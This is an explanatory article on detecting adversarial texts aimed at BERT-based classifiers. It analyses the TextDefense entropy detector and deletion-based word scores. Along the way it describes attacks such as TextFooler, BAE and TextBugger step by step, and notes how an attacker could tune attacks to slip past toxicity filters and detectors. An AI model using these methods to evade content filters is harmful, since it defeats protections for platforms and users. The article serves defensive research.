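# Detecting adversarial text with deletion-based word importance and entropy scores

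## Adversarial text and the task of detecting it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, "toxic" or "non-toxic" to a comment, or a topic to a news story. Companies use classifiers to rank products by their reviews and to filter abusive posts. An adversarial text is one that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader should still understand it the same way. Some defences make the classifier more robust, for instance by training it on altered texts. Others add a detector, a separate test that checks whether someone has altered an incoming text. One family of detectors deletes words one at a time and records how much the classifier's output changes.

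*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A film review opens with "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later calls the film a sick joke. The classifier labels it negative, but switches to positive when "worst" is replaced with "tough" and "sick" with "silly". A person would find "tough trash" an odd phrase but would be unlikely to read it as praise.

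For every label the classifier computes a raw score, the logit. The original review has a logit of 3.44 for "negative" and −3.46 for "positive"; the altered one has −1.85 and 2.17. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

confidence in label y = exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), where K is the number of labels.

By this formula, the classifier's confidence is about 0.999 that the original text is negative and about 0.98 that the altered text is positive. The margin is the logit of the predicted label minus the highest logit among the other labels, here 6.90 before the change and 4.02 after it. The decision boundary consists of the inputs with a margin of zero, where the classifier is about to switch labels. With two labels, the confidence at the boundary is exactly 0.5, but with more labels the predicted label's confidence can be lower.

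### How the attacks work

Most attacks on text classifiers follow the same two steps. The attacker ranks the words by their importance to the classifier's output, then replaces them one by one, starting with the most important, until the label changes.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack called TextFooler. It scores each word by how far the classifier's confidence in the true label falls when that word is deleted. It then sorts the words by score and drops function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would break the grammar. For the top word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms using word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together). It keeps the candidates that are the same part of speech and leave the whole sentence similar enough to the original. If any of them changes the predicted label, TextFooler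 picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning and stops. Otherwise, it picks the candidate that most lowers confidence in the true label and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues tried this attack on a film-review classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained to fill in missing words. Changing 6.1% of the words cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack used only the classifier's outputs, not its internals, but it needed 1,134 queries for an average review of 215 words.

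Other word-level attacks, which swap whole words for other real words, differ from TextFooler mainly in where they find replacements. Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and swaps names of people or places for other names of the same type. It orders replacements by the product of how much the best synonym lowers confidence and a weight for how much the original word mattered (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*).

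BAE and BERT-Attack both use BERT to generate new words. In *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), the attacker hides a word, or inserts a blank beside it, and BERT fills the gap. A similarity filter is essential because "bad" fits the gap in "the food was ___" as well as "good" does. On Amazon reviews, BAE cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 96% to 11% when it could either replace or insert a word at each position, while TextFooler cut it to 30%. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word in place while BERT proposes substitutes, so that the suggestions stay closer to the original meaning. It cut the film-review classifier's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of words, and it used 454 queries, well under half of TextFooler's number.

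Character-level attacks misspell words. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, which swaps two letters of an important word, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one. This works because a word-based classifier has a finite dictionary. It treats "taem" as "unknown" and loses whatever "team" contributed to the label. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines character-level and word-level changes. It generates five variants of each chosen word: one with a space inserted, one with a letter deleted, one with two letters swapped, one with a look-alike character ("fo0lish"), and one whole-word substitute. The attack keeps the variant that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label.

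A spelling checker undoes much of the character-level damage, as Mosca and colleagues note, but it has nothing to correct in "tough trash". For that reason most work on detection concentrates on word-level attacks. (There are sentence-level attacks too, which paraphrase a text or add whole sentences to it. They play little part in what follows.)

Adversarial texts mostly keep their meaning, though less reliably than the definition requires. In the TextBugger reader study, people still recognised 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. When Garg and Ramakrishnan asked annotators to judge sentiment on three datasets, the annotators gave the expected label to between 90% and 96% of the original texts, but to only 79% to 83% of those that TextFooler had altered. Some of the "errors" that an attack produces therefore come from texts whose meaning did change.

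DeepWordBug, as Gao and colleagues describe it, alters a set number of top-ranked words, but TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack and TextBugger all stop at the first replacement that changes the label. From this early stopping, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) infer in *TextDefense* that most adversarial texts lie close to the decision boundary and are therefore easier to detect. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *RTD-Guard*.

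The inference holds as a tendency, but it can be wrong about individual texts. Because words are discrete, one replacement may move a text far past the boundary. The "tough trash" review ended at a confidence of 0.98. Four examples that Ren and colleagues print ended at 0.34, 0.69, 0.75 and 0.87, and the 0.34 came from a classifier with four labels. The stopping rule guarantees only that the classifier still gave the right label one replacement earlier.

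An attacker can also choose a different stopping point. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that builds 16 known attacks from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming words and a search method. An attacker can therefore change the goal from "any wrong label" to "a wrong label with high confidence" without changing the other three parts. The resulting texts lie far from the decision boundary, and *ADDMU* (2022) reports that earlier detection methods perform poorly on such texts.

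### What the detector has to do

The detector receives one text, without the original, and must either flag it or pass it. Anyone comparing both versions of the review could see that "worst" had been changed to "tough", but the detector has only the version with "tough trash", the label "positive", and whatever else it can extract from the classifier. It cannot check whether that label is correct. Many clean texts, meaning texts that nobody has altered to fool the classifier, also contain odd phrases and misspellings.

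Flagging an adversarial text does not undo the attack, but Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that some uses do not require that. A company that analyses reviews to learn what its customers think gains nothing from an attacker's text, even if the classifier recovers the right label, so discarding the text is better.

Yoo and colleagues also describe how researchers build test sets for detectors. They attack texts that the classifier labels correctly and use the successful attacks as the adversarial half of the set. The clean half comes from either a separate sample or the same one, and in the second case many adversarial texts appear alongside their originals. Researchers normally discard failed attacks, although a deployed detector would also receive them.

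### Measuring a detector

Suppose that an attacker works on 600 texts and gets 500 of them mislabelled. A tester mixes these 500 with 500 clean texts and runs the detector, with the following (invented) result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial texts | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Clean texts | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, 400 of 500, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags, 50 of 500, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, 400 of 450, or 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or 0.84. Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of texts. Half of the texts in this sample are adversarial, and both measures would drop if that share were smaller.

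All of these figures also depend on a threshold. Most detectors compute a score for each text and flag the text when the score is high enough, so a lower threshold catches more adversarial texts and raises more false alarms. To compare detectors fairly, Yoo and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 10% and report the true positive rate there, and Zhu and colleagues do the same. (The wording that Yoo and colleagues give for the true positive rate actually describes precision.)

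AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two clean texts score 0.02 and 0.05 and two adversarial texts score 0.04 and 0.09, the adversarial text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor true positive rate at the low false positive rates that an operator would accept, so both measures are worth checking.

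The attack success rate measures how often the attacker succeeds. Without a detector, it is 500 of 600 in the example, or 83%. With the detector, an attack succeeds only if the text is both mislabelled and unflagged, which leaves 100 of 600, or 17%. The lower figure assumes that the attacker ignores the detector, but an attacker who knows about it can keep searching for a text that gets past both the classifier and the detector.

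### What a detector needs

Detectors also differ in the access to the classifier that they require. The usual terms are black-box and white-box, which *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies to attackers. A black-box method submits texts and reads the classifier's outputs, which for the detectors discussed here must include confidences or logits, not just a label. A white-box method needs access to the classifier's internals. Often these are its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change, but they can also be the features it computes on the way to a label. For example, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) hides important words and measures how far the text's internal representation moves.

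Training is a separate matter. Some detectors are themselves classifiers that learn from a stock of adversarial examples, and they may do worse on attacks missing from that stock. Either kind of access can go with either kind of preparation:

| | No training on adversarial examples | Training on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | TextDefense, RTD-Guard | WDR |
| Gradients or internal features | RDE | TextShield (2023) |

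WDR, a detector by Mosca and colleagues, learns from the margins left after each word is removed. RDE, by Yoo and colleagues, flags texts whose internal features are unusual compared with those of the classifier's training texts. *TextShield* (2023) feeds word-importance scores, such as those computed from gradients, into a trained detector. An earlier system of the same name instead translates altered text back into clean text.

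The two columns are less distinct than they look. TextDefense trains no model, but Shen and colleagues still generate some adversarial examples to choose its threshold. A "queries only" detector can also need many queries. One that deletes each word of a 215-word review in turn must query the classifier 216 times, including once for the intact text, while RTD-Guard, which hides a handful of suspicious words at once, makes two queries.

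## Scoring each word by deleting it

To score a word, a detector compares the classifier's confidence before and after deleting it:

s_i = F_y(text) − F_y(text without word i)

F_y is the classifier's confidence in y, the label it gave the intact text. The score can range from −1 to 1. A large positive score means that confidence falls sharply without the word, so the word supported the label. A negative score means that confidence rises, so the word counted against the label. A score near zero means that deleting the word made hardly any difference. *AISA* (2026), a paper on AI for highway-construction safety, interprets the scores the same way and describes near-zero words as ones that "the prediction did not depend on". This description holds only while all the other words stay in place.

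The "tough trash" review provides some real numbers. Mosca and colleagues printed the logits that remain after removing each of four words from either version, and softmax turns these into the scores below. (They put a token meaning "unknown word" in the gap instead of closing it.)

| Word removed | Clean review, "negative": margin left | Score | Altered review, "positive": margin left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
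| none | 6.90 | | 4.02 | |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | 0.030 | −3.64 | 0.957 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | below 0.001 | −2.75 | 0.922 |
| "absolutely" | 6.85 | below 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.295 |
| "realized" | 6.88 | below 0.001 | 2.43 | 0.063 |

Deleting even "worst" from the clean review lowers the classifier's confidence by only 0.03, while deleting "absolutely" from the altered review lowers it by almost 0.3, although the attacker never touched that word.

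TextFooler ranks words with the same formula as long as the deletion leaves the label unchanged. If the label changes from Y to some other label Z, Jin and colleagues add the rise in confidence in Z:

score = [F_Y(text) − F_Y(text without word i)] + [F_Z(text without word i) − F_Z(text)]

With two labels, one confidence rises by as much as the other falls, so the score doubles when a deletion changes the label. This cannot alter the ranking, because such a deletion leaves confidence in Y below 0.5 and so already ranks above every deletion that keeps the label. With three labels, the ranking can change. For example, if the confidences start at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, deleting one word might give 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and deleting another might give 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08. The first word causes the larger fall, 0.10 against 0.08, but the second changes the label, and adding the 0.20 rise in the new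 label brings its score to 0.28. TextDefense leaves out the extra terms.

### From explanation to attack and detection

Researchers first used these scores to explain classifiers. According to *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced the technique in 2008 by comparing a classifier's predictions with and without one feature of the input. The feature can be a word, a sentence, or a patch of pixels in an image.

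Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to neural networks that read text. They measured the relative change in the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so their scores can be far larger than 1. For one network trained on film reviews, "masterpiece" ranked highest with a score of 104. (Their formula as printed has the opposite sign to the scores they report.)

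The negative scores are more instructive than the positive ones because they show which words mislead the network. The network did better without "revelatory", which scored −0.90 in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". It also did better without "bonehead", which scored −0.82 in a very positive review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

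Attacks such as TextFooler use explanations of this kind to choose which words to change. Detectors later applied the same calculation to the attacks' output. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to record, and how to summarise the feature's influence. Detectors make similar choices. TextDefense deletes words, records confidence and condenses the scores into one entropy value, while WDR replaces words with unknown-word tokens, records margins and passes them to a trained model.

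### Label shift

An attacker and a detector can apply the same formula and still measure different things. TextFooler ranks words by their effect on the true label, whereas the detector knows only the label that the attack produced. For the film review, the attacker's scores concern "negative" and the detector's concern "positive". The name for this mismatch is label shift. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means a change in how common each label is.)

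Shen and colleagues call y "the target label" in their formula, but they interpret a positive score as support for the predicted label, the only label a deployed detector has.

With two labels, switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every score but not its size. TextDefense uses absolute values, so it would get the same result from either label on the same text. With more labels, the size can change too. If deleting a word changes the confidences for three labels from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the word scores 0 for the first label and 0.2 for the second.

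More importantly, the attacker and the detector score different texts. The detector has no access to the words that the attacker replaced, and it gives its highest scores to the words that now support the wrong label. Sometimes these are the replacements themselves. For example, removing either "tough" or "silly" restores the label "negative". But a replacement can also work because it gives the classifier no useful information. If "taem" is such a word, deleting it should have little effect, and the high scores should go to words that the attacker didn't change. The highest-scoring word is therefore not necessarily an altered one.

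### Why the score depends on confidence

A deletion changes the logits, and softmax converts that change into a change in confidence. With two labels, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. This curve is steep around m = 0 and almost flat at large margins, so the same change in margin can produce very different scores. Here is what happens when a deletion lowers the margin by 0.5:

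| Margin before | Confidence before | Confidence after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.426 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.818 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9959 | 0.0016 |

The word contributes the same amount to the margin in every row, yet its score in the top row is nearly 80 times its score in the bottom row. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), where p is the confidence. The slope falls from 0.25 at the decision boundary to about 0.0025 at a margin of 6.

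Two consequences follow, though both are deductions from the formula and not experimental results. First, a text just past the decision boundary should get large scores for many of its words, including words that have little to do with the label, because even a small shift in the margin becomes visible. Attacks that stop at the first change of label should often produce such texts. Second, a clean text that the classifier finds ambiguous, such as a lukewarm review, should get large scores for exactly the same reason. At a margin of 0.2, the arithmetic is the same whether or not anyone has tampered with the text. (An attacker who pushes the margin up to 6 benefits from the flat part of the curve instead.)

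Confidence explains only part of the difference in scores. Removing "absolutely" lowered the margin by 0.05 in the clean review and by 3.23 in the altered one, so the deletion had a larger effect on the altered review even before softmax. The altered review's lower margin then magnified the difference. If its margin had also fallen by only 0.05, its score would have been 0.0009 instead of 0.295. If the clean review's margin had fallen by 3.23, its score would still have been only 0.024. The larger effect before softmax fits Shen and colleagues' explanation for high scores, which is that irrelevant words gain influence once an attack has removed the informative ones. But this is one pair of texts, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

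Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), remove the dependence on the classifier's confidence. With two labels and natural logarithms, they equal the margin. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) uses them for image classifiers because several image crops had probabilities close to 100%, where probability saturates but log-odds do not. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, score words by the change in log-odds using base-2 logarithms, so a fall of 0.5 in a two-label margin always counts as 0.72, whatever the starting margin. This is reasonable for an explanation, because a word should not get a lower influence score just because the classifier is confident. A detector that used log-odds instead of probability would probably raise fewer false alarms on ambiguous texts, but it would also lose any advantage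 it got from adversarial texts lying close to the decision boundary.

### What a single deletion can miss

Deleting one word at a time understates the importance of redundant words. In an invented review, "superb" and "brilliant" each add 4 to the margin, and no other word affects it. Deleting either word reduces the margin from 8 to 4 and confidence from 0.9997 to 0.982, so each word scores 0.018. Deleting both reduces the margin to 0 and confidence to 0.5, a drop of 0.50, but the separate scores add up to less than 0.04.

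Softmax alone causes the problem in this example, but a network can also saturate internally. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) describes image classifiers whose output stays the same when some of the features supporting it are removed. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) turns this into a test by constructing two features that are each enough to produce the output. A good explanation should credit both equally, but removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so this method gives them no credit.

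One remedy is to delete words in groups, but the number of possible groups grows rapidly with the length of the text. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, and had to train a second model to approximate this set in hotel reviews.

Redundancy is less of a problem for detection than for explanation. Shen and colleagues show a clean television review with several words of praise ("very good", "great"), in which every word scores close to zero. A detector that looks for high scores would correctly let it pass. But the detector could miss an adversarial text in which several words each support the wrong label, because deleting one leaves the others to support that label, so each word scores low.

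Evidence also suggests that single deletions usually have little effect on clean texts. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from the inputs of BERT classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on film-review sentences, by 4.9 on pairs of sentences whose logical relation the classifier had to judge, and by 1.1 on reading-comprehension passages, which averaged 299 tokens. When they deleted about half of the tokens, it fell by 16 to 26 points. The small drops suggest that someone trying to explain a classifier's decision can learn little from one deletion. They are useful for detection, though, because a large change in the classifier's output stands out more if clean texts rarely produce one. However, accuracy changes only when predicted labels change, and a deletion score can be high even if the label stays the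 same.

A word's score also depends on the other words in the text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question and recomputed the scores. In "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?", "advertisement" was the most important word at first but became the least important after they removed "QuickBooks". An attacker who replaces several words may likewise change the scores of all the others, which is another reason not to treat a high score as a sign that someone altered that word.

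Finally, a text with a word deleted differs from the texts the classifier trained on, so the classifier's confidence may mean very little and can stay too high. Feng and colleagues asked a model "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and had it find the answer in a passage about two teams. Without "Broncos", nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model still picked the right answer, and its confidence in where that answer starts rose from 0.90 to 0.92. When they kept deleting words from other questions, the model often stayed confident with only one or two words left. They cut one question about how Tesla spent an investor's money down to "did", and confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

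Confidence can also fall when the replaced token adds little meaning. Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding token, a filler normally used only to make texts the same length. Confidence in "positive" dropped from 0.979 to 0.890, so this score would rate the comma as fairly important.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this matters because a classifier hasn't learned how to treat inputs with missing words, so its output for them depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start its training. They propose adding texts with most of their words removed to the training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete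 texts.

The objection matters less for a detector than for an explanation, which has to reflect what the classifier learned. A detector only needs deletions to affect the classifier's output differently on adversarial and clean texts, for whatever reason. But effects that depend on accidents of training may vary between two separately trained copies of the same classifier, so a threshold chosen for one copy may not suit the other. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) cautions more generally that deletion scores are only as reliable as the confidence values used to compute them, and that neural networks tend to be overconfident even on ordinary texts.

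### Deleting a word or replacing it

Deleting a word moves all later words forward and can create new phrases, as when "not very good" becomes "not good". Replacing the word with an unknown-word token or a mask token (the blank that BERT learned to fill during pre-training) keeps the other words in position but inserts something that hardly ever occurs in real texts. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) notes that both deletion and the unknown-word token can produce ungrammatical input.

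Kim and colleagues refused to test the mask token, arguing that it must confuse a classifier that never saw it while being trained on its task, but Hase and colleagues found it to be one of the two best ways to remove tokens. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how well accuracy held up. The other best method was to leave the token in place and block the network from attending to it. True deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking, and replacing a token's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Perhaps the mask token works well because BERT saw it in pre-training. However, these differences come from texts with large parts missing, and they may be much smaller when only one word is removed.

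Kim and colleagues fill the gap left by a deleted word. They use BERT to propose words for it and average the classifier's confidence over the proposals, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each. In their tests, this identified important words better than padding or unknown-word tokens did. Pham and colleagues objected that the main test favoured the method, because it also used BERT to replace words. When they scored the methods by deleting words instead, plain deletion came first and BERT's proposals last. They acknowledge that this test favours deletion, so they added four others, which gave no evidence that BERT's proposals were better.

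They also found that this happens because the average barely differs from the original confidence when BERT can guess the missing word. Such a word scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in "hot air balloons", so "hot" can't look important there. This flaw might help a detector, since predictable words would score low while odd ones, such as "tough" before "trash", could still score high. That is speculation, and the flaw would help least against BERT-Attack, whose replacements are words that BERT suggested.

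The choice of method often depends on access to the classifier. Blocking attention requires control over the classifier's internals, and a service that accepts only plain text may not accept special tokens. Deletion works with any classifier that returns confidences. For that reason, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses deletion to compare BERT-style classifiers with text-generating language models only through repeated calls to a prediction service.

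## Turning the word scores into one entropy score

Deleting each word of an 88-word review in turn gives 88 scores, which TextDefense combines into one entropy score. Shen and colleagues chose entropy after comparing clean texts with their adversarial versions.

### Score patterns in clean and adversarial texts

The clean texts showed two patterns. In some, such as the television review full of praise, every word scored close to zero. In others, a few words scored high and the rest stayed near zero. For example, the highest score was about 0.15 in a complaint about a product whose plastic ring broke off after a few uses. The high-scoring words were ones that matter for the task, such as words of praise or complaint in a review.

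In the adversarial texts, many words scored high, including words unrelated to the label. One clean review begins "No mess, no waste: Great product. Very easy to use." The altered version begins "Nope me ss, no waste: Great product. Very uncomplicated to usage", with a look-alike character in place of the "a" in "Great". Word scores reach only about 0.006 in the clean version but range from roughly −0.25 to 0.5 in the altered one. The negative scores presumably belong to words that still support the right label.

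Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attacker's word replacements. A misspelled word often becomes an unknown token, and the classifier may never have learned the meaning of a rare synonym. Either way, irrelevant words gain influence until the label changes. (An attacker can also swap in a neutral word, but Shen and colleagues don't count that as a valid attack because it changes the text's meaning.) They compare this with human reading. A reader can work out the meaning of a coherent text in several ways, but has to piece together the meaning of an adversarial text from words that barely relate to it.

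This explanation is plausible, but comparing score patterns doesn't test it. A text close to the decision boundary would also have many high scores, even if the classifier interpreted the replacement words correctly.

The pattern also appears in images. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, scored pixels in much the same way, setting one at a time to a reference value such as zero. The scores were more spread out in adversarial images than in the originals. Rare synonyms and misspellings can't explain this result. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks tend to push inputs into regions where the classifier's decision is unstable.

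Both explanations could be partly right for text. Their predictions differ most clearly for adversarial texts that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. If irrelevant words determine the decision, some of them should keep high scores in these texts, but if the text's closeness to the decision boundary is responsible, the scores should shrink. Yang and colleagues found that the spread of the scores detected adversarial images poorly once those images varied in confidence, which favours the second explanation.

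### The algorithm

TextDefense processes an incoming text in three steps:

1. It computes the deletion score s_i of every word.
2. It combines the scores into the entropy score, H = −Σ |s_i| log |s_i|, counting a score of zero as a contribution of zero.
3. It flags the text if H is above the threshold.

The absolute values are necessary because a negative number has no real logarithm. They also make a word that strongly opposes the predicted label count as much as one that strongly supports it. Shen and colleagues prefer deletion to gradients partly because models such as BERT split unusual words into several tokens, and deletion removes the whole word while a gradient describes only one token.

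To set the threshold, the operator runs any available attack on some clean texts, computes H for the clean and attacked versions, and picks the threshold that gives the highest F1 on this sample. In their main tests, Shen and colleagues used 100 adversarial texts from TextBugger and TextFooler, along with the clean originals.

The best threshold varied little between attacks. When they tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.09 against seven attacks, the best was 0.04 for TextBugger, 0.06 for PWWS and 0.05 for the other five. Raising the threshold from 0.04 to 0.06 lowered F1 for TextBugger only from 0.911 to 0.903. The best threshold was also always 0.04 or 0.05 whether they used 50, 100, 200 or 500 adversarial texts. They conclude that an operator could simply pick a value between 0.04 and 0.06, although they recommend 0.07 for their two datasets of toxic comments.

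These values come from samples with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. If adversarial texts are rare, false alarms lower precision more, so the threshold with the highest F1 will usually be higher.

### Why the entropy score is not an entropy

In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. It equals −Σ p_i log p_i, where the p_i are the probabilities of the possible outcomes and add up to 1. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Deletion scores don't form a probability distribution. Their absolute values can add up to nearly 0 or to more than 1, and TextDefense doesn't rescale them.

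Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, do rescale the scores. They divide each feature's absolute score by the sum of all the absolute scores to get its share of the importance, then compute the entropy of the shares. This entropy measures how complex an explanation is. It is 0 when one feature has all the importance and highest when every feature has an equal share. They want explanations simple enough for people to follow, and only the shares matter for that purpose.

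A detector also needs to know how large the scores are. Here are three invented texts of ten words each, with natural logarithms:

| Scores | Pattern it imitates | Total | H | Entropy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten words at 0.001 | clean, no word matters much | 0.01 | 0.07 | 2.30 |
| one word at 0.9, nine at 0.001 | clean, one decisive word | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| ten words at 0.1 | adversarial | 1.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

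Rescaling gives every word a share of one tenth whether the scores are all 0.001 or all 0.1, so true entropy can't separate a very stable clean text from the adversarial pattern. The plain total separates those two texts easily but barely distinguishes the adversarial pattern from a clean text with one decisive word. H is much higher for the adversarial pattern than for either clean text.

A little algebra shows why. If A is the total of the absolute scores and E is their entropy after rescaling, then

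H = A × (E − log A).

H therefore depends on both the size of the scores and how evenly they are spread. When A is very small, H is small however even the scores are. H is also low when A is large but one word accounts for nearly all of it, because E is then close to zero. H is high only when many words in the text have substantial scores.

The contribution of a single word, −x log x for an absolute score of x, behaves unusually:

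| Absolute score x | Contribution to H |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 0.37 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0 |

Each word's contribution to H, −x log x, peaks at x = 1/e (about 0.37) and then falls to zero at x = 1. A word whose deletion lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.9 therefore adds about as much to H as one whose deletion lowers it by 0.026.

In the altered "tough trash" review, "tough" and "silly" both score above 0.9 but together contribute only 0.12 to the entropy score. "Absolutely" contributes 0.36 and "realized" 0.17, so most of the evidence that this text is adversarial comes from unaltered words. The four words contribute 0.65 in total, compared with 0.11 for the corresponding four words in the clean review.

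The same property can hide an attack. If an attacker replaced one word in a short text and the new word alone made the classifier confident in the wrong label, the other words would score near zero, as in a clean text with one decisive word, and H would be low.

Shen and colleagues justify the formula by treating a word's score as the information it holds about the label. They interpret a high H as a sign that a text has more redundant information than a normal text would. The arithmetic doesn't support this interpretation very well. A word that decides the label almost by itself is informative but adds little to H, and the clean television review has low scores despite plenty of redundant praise. It is safer to treat H as a statistic that happens to respond to the pattern of word scores found in adversarial text.

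Some other detectors use "entropy" for a different quantity. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) describes a filter that computes the entropy of a language model's probabilities over its vocabulary and rejects a prompt if the value is too high, on the assumption that adversarial inputs make the model uncertain about its output. This is a true entropy because it is computed from real probabilities, but it measures the model's uncertainty about a single input and doesn't involve deleting words. The threshold depends on the average entropy in each dataset, so it is unrelated to TextDefense's 0.04 to 0.07.

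### A sum or an average

Shen and colleagues print H as a sum over the words in a text, but their numbers make sense only if H is an average per word. The reviews in their Amazon dataset have 88 words on average. If every word in such a review scored just 0.001, the sum would be 0.61, nearly nine times a threshold of 0.07, so a detector that used the sum would flag this very stable text. In the complaint about the plastic ring, the word that scored about 0.15 would alone add 0.28 to the sum.

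An average fits the reported results much better than a sum. For the review with 88 scores of 0.001, the average is 0.007, well below the threshold. An average can't exceed 0.37, the peak of the curve, which is consistent with the 0 to 0.25 axis on Shen and colleagues' histogram of clean and adversarial texts. They also found that scoring a random sample of the words gives nearly the same value as scoring all of them, as you would expect of an average. A sum over 10 of 88 words would be about a ninth of the full sum.

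Averaging is also the more sensible choice because a sum grows with the length of the text. If every word scores 0.001 in a 228-word film review and 0.03 in a 16-word tweet, the sums of their entropy terms are almost equal, at 1.57 and 1.68, although the classifier's decision is far more fragile for the tweet. The averages are 0.007 and 0.105. Film reviews in the paper's data average 228 words and tweets 16, yet the recommended thresholds are 0.06 and 0.07. It would be very surprising for them to be that close if H were a sum.

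With averages, the three ten-word texts score 0.007, 0.016 and 0.23, so a threshold of 0.05 flags only the adversarial pattern. The four words from the "tough trash" review average 0.03 in the clean version and 0.16 in the altered one. (The averages for the complete reviews would differ.)

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so anyone implementing the detector also has to choose one. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 raises every value by 44%, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.072. The base doesn't affect AUC, because it doesn't change how the texts rank. Dividing by the number of words can change the ranking, and therefore the AUC.

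### Would a simpler statistic do as well?

Shen and colleagues compared entropy with eight ordinary statistics, each computed from the deletion scores of a text. They tested all nine against TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS. Averaged over the three attacks, the AUCs are:

| Statistic | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Entropy score | 0.975 |
| Quartile deviation (third quartile minus first) | 0.972 |
| Standard deviation | 0.933 |
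| Range (highest minus lowest) | 0.915 |
| Third quartile | 0.901 |
| Mean | 0.702 |
| Midrange (halfway between highest and lowest) | 0.655 |
| Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.369 |
| First quartile | 0.222 |

Entropy performed best against every attack, but its lead over quartile deviation was never more than 0.004, and another sample of texts could easily reverse a gap that small. Quartile deviation, which measures the spread of the middle half of the scores, worked about as well in this test, so the method does not need entropy's logarithm.

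A single decisive word hardly affects entropy or quartile deviation. In the ten-word text with one score of 0.9 and nine of 0.001, both quartiles are 0.001, so the quartile deviation is zero. The standard deviation is 0.27 and the range is 0.90, so a detector using either of these can mistake a clean text with one important word for an adversarial one. This probably accounts for some of the lower AUCs of standard deviation and range.

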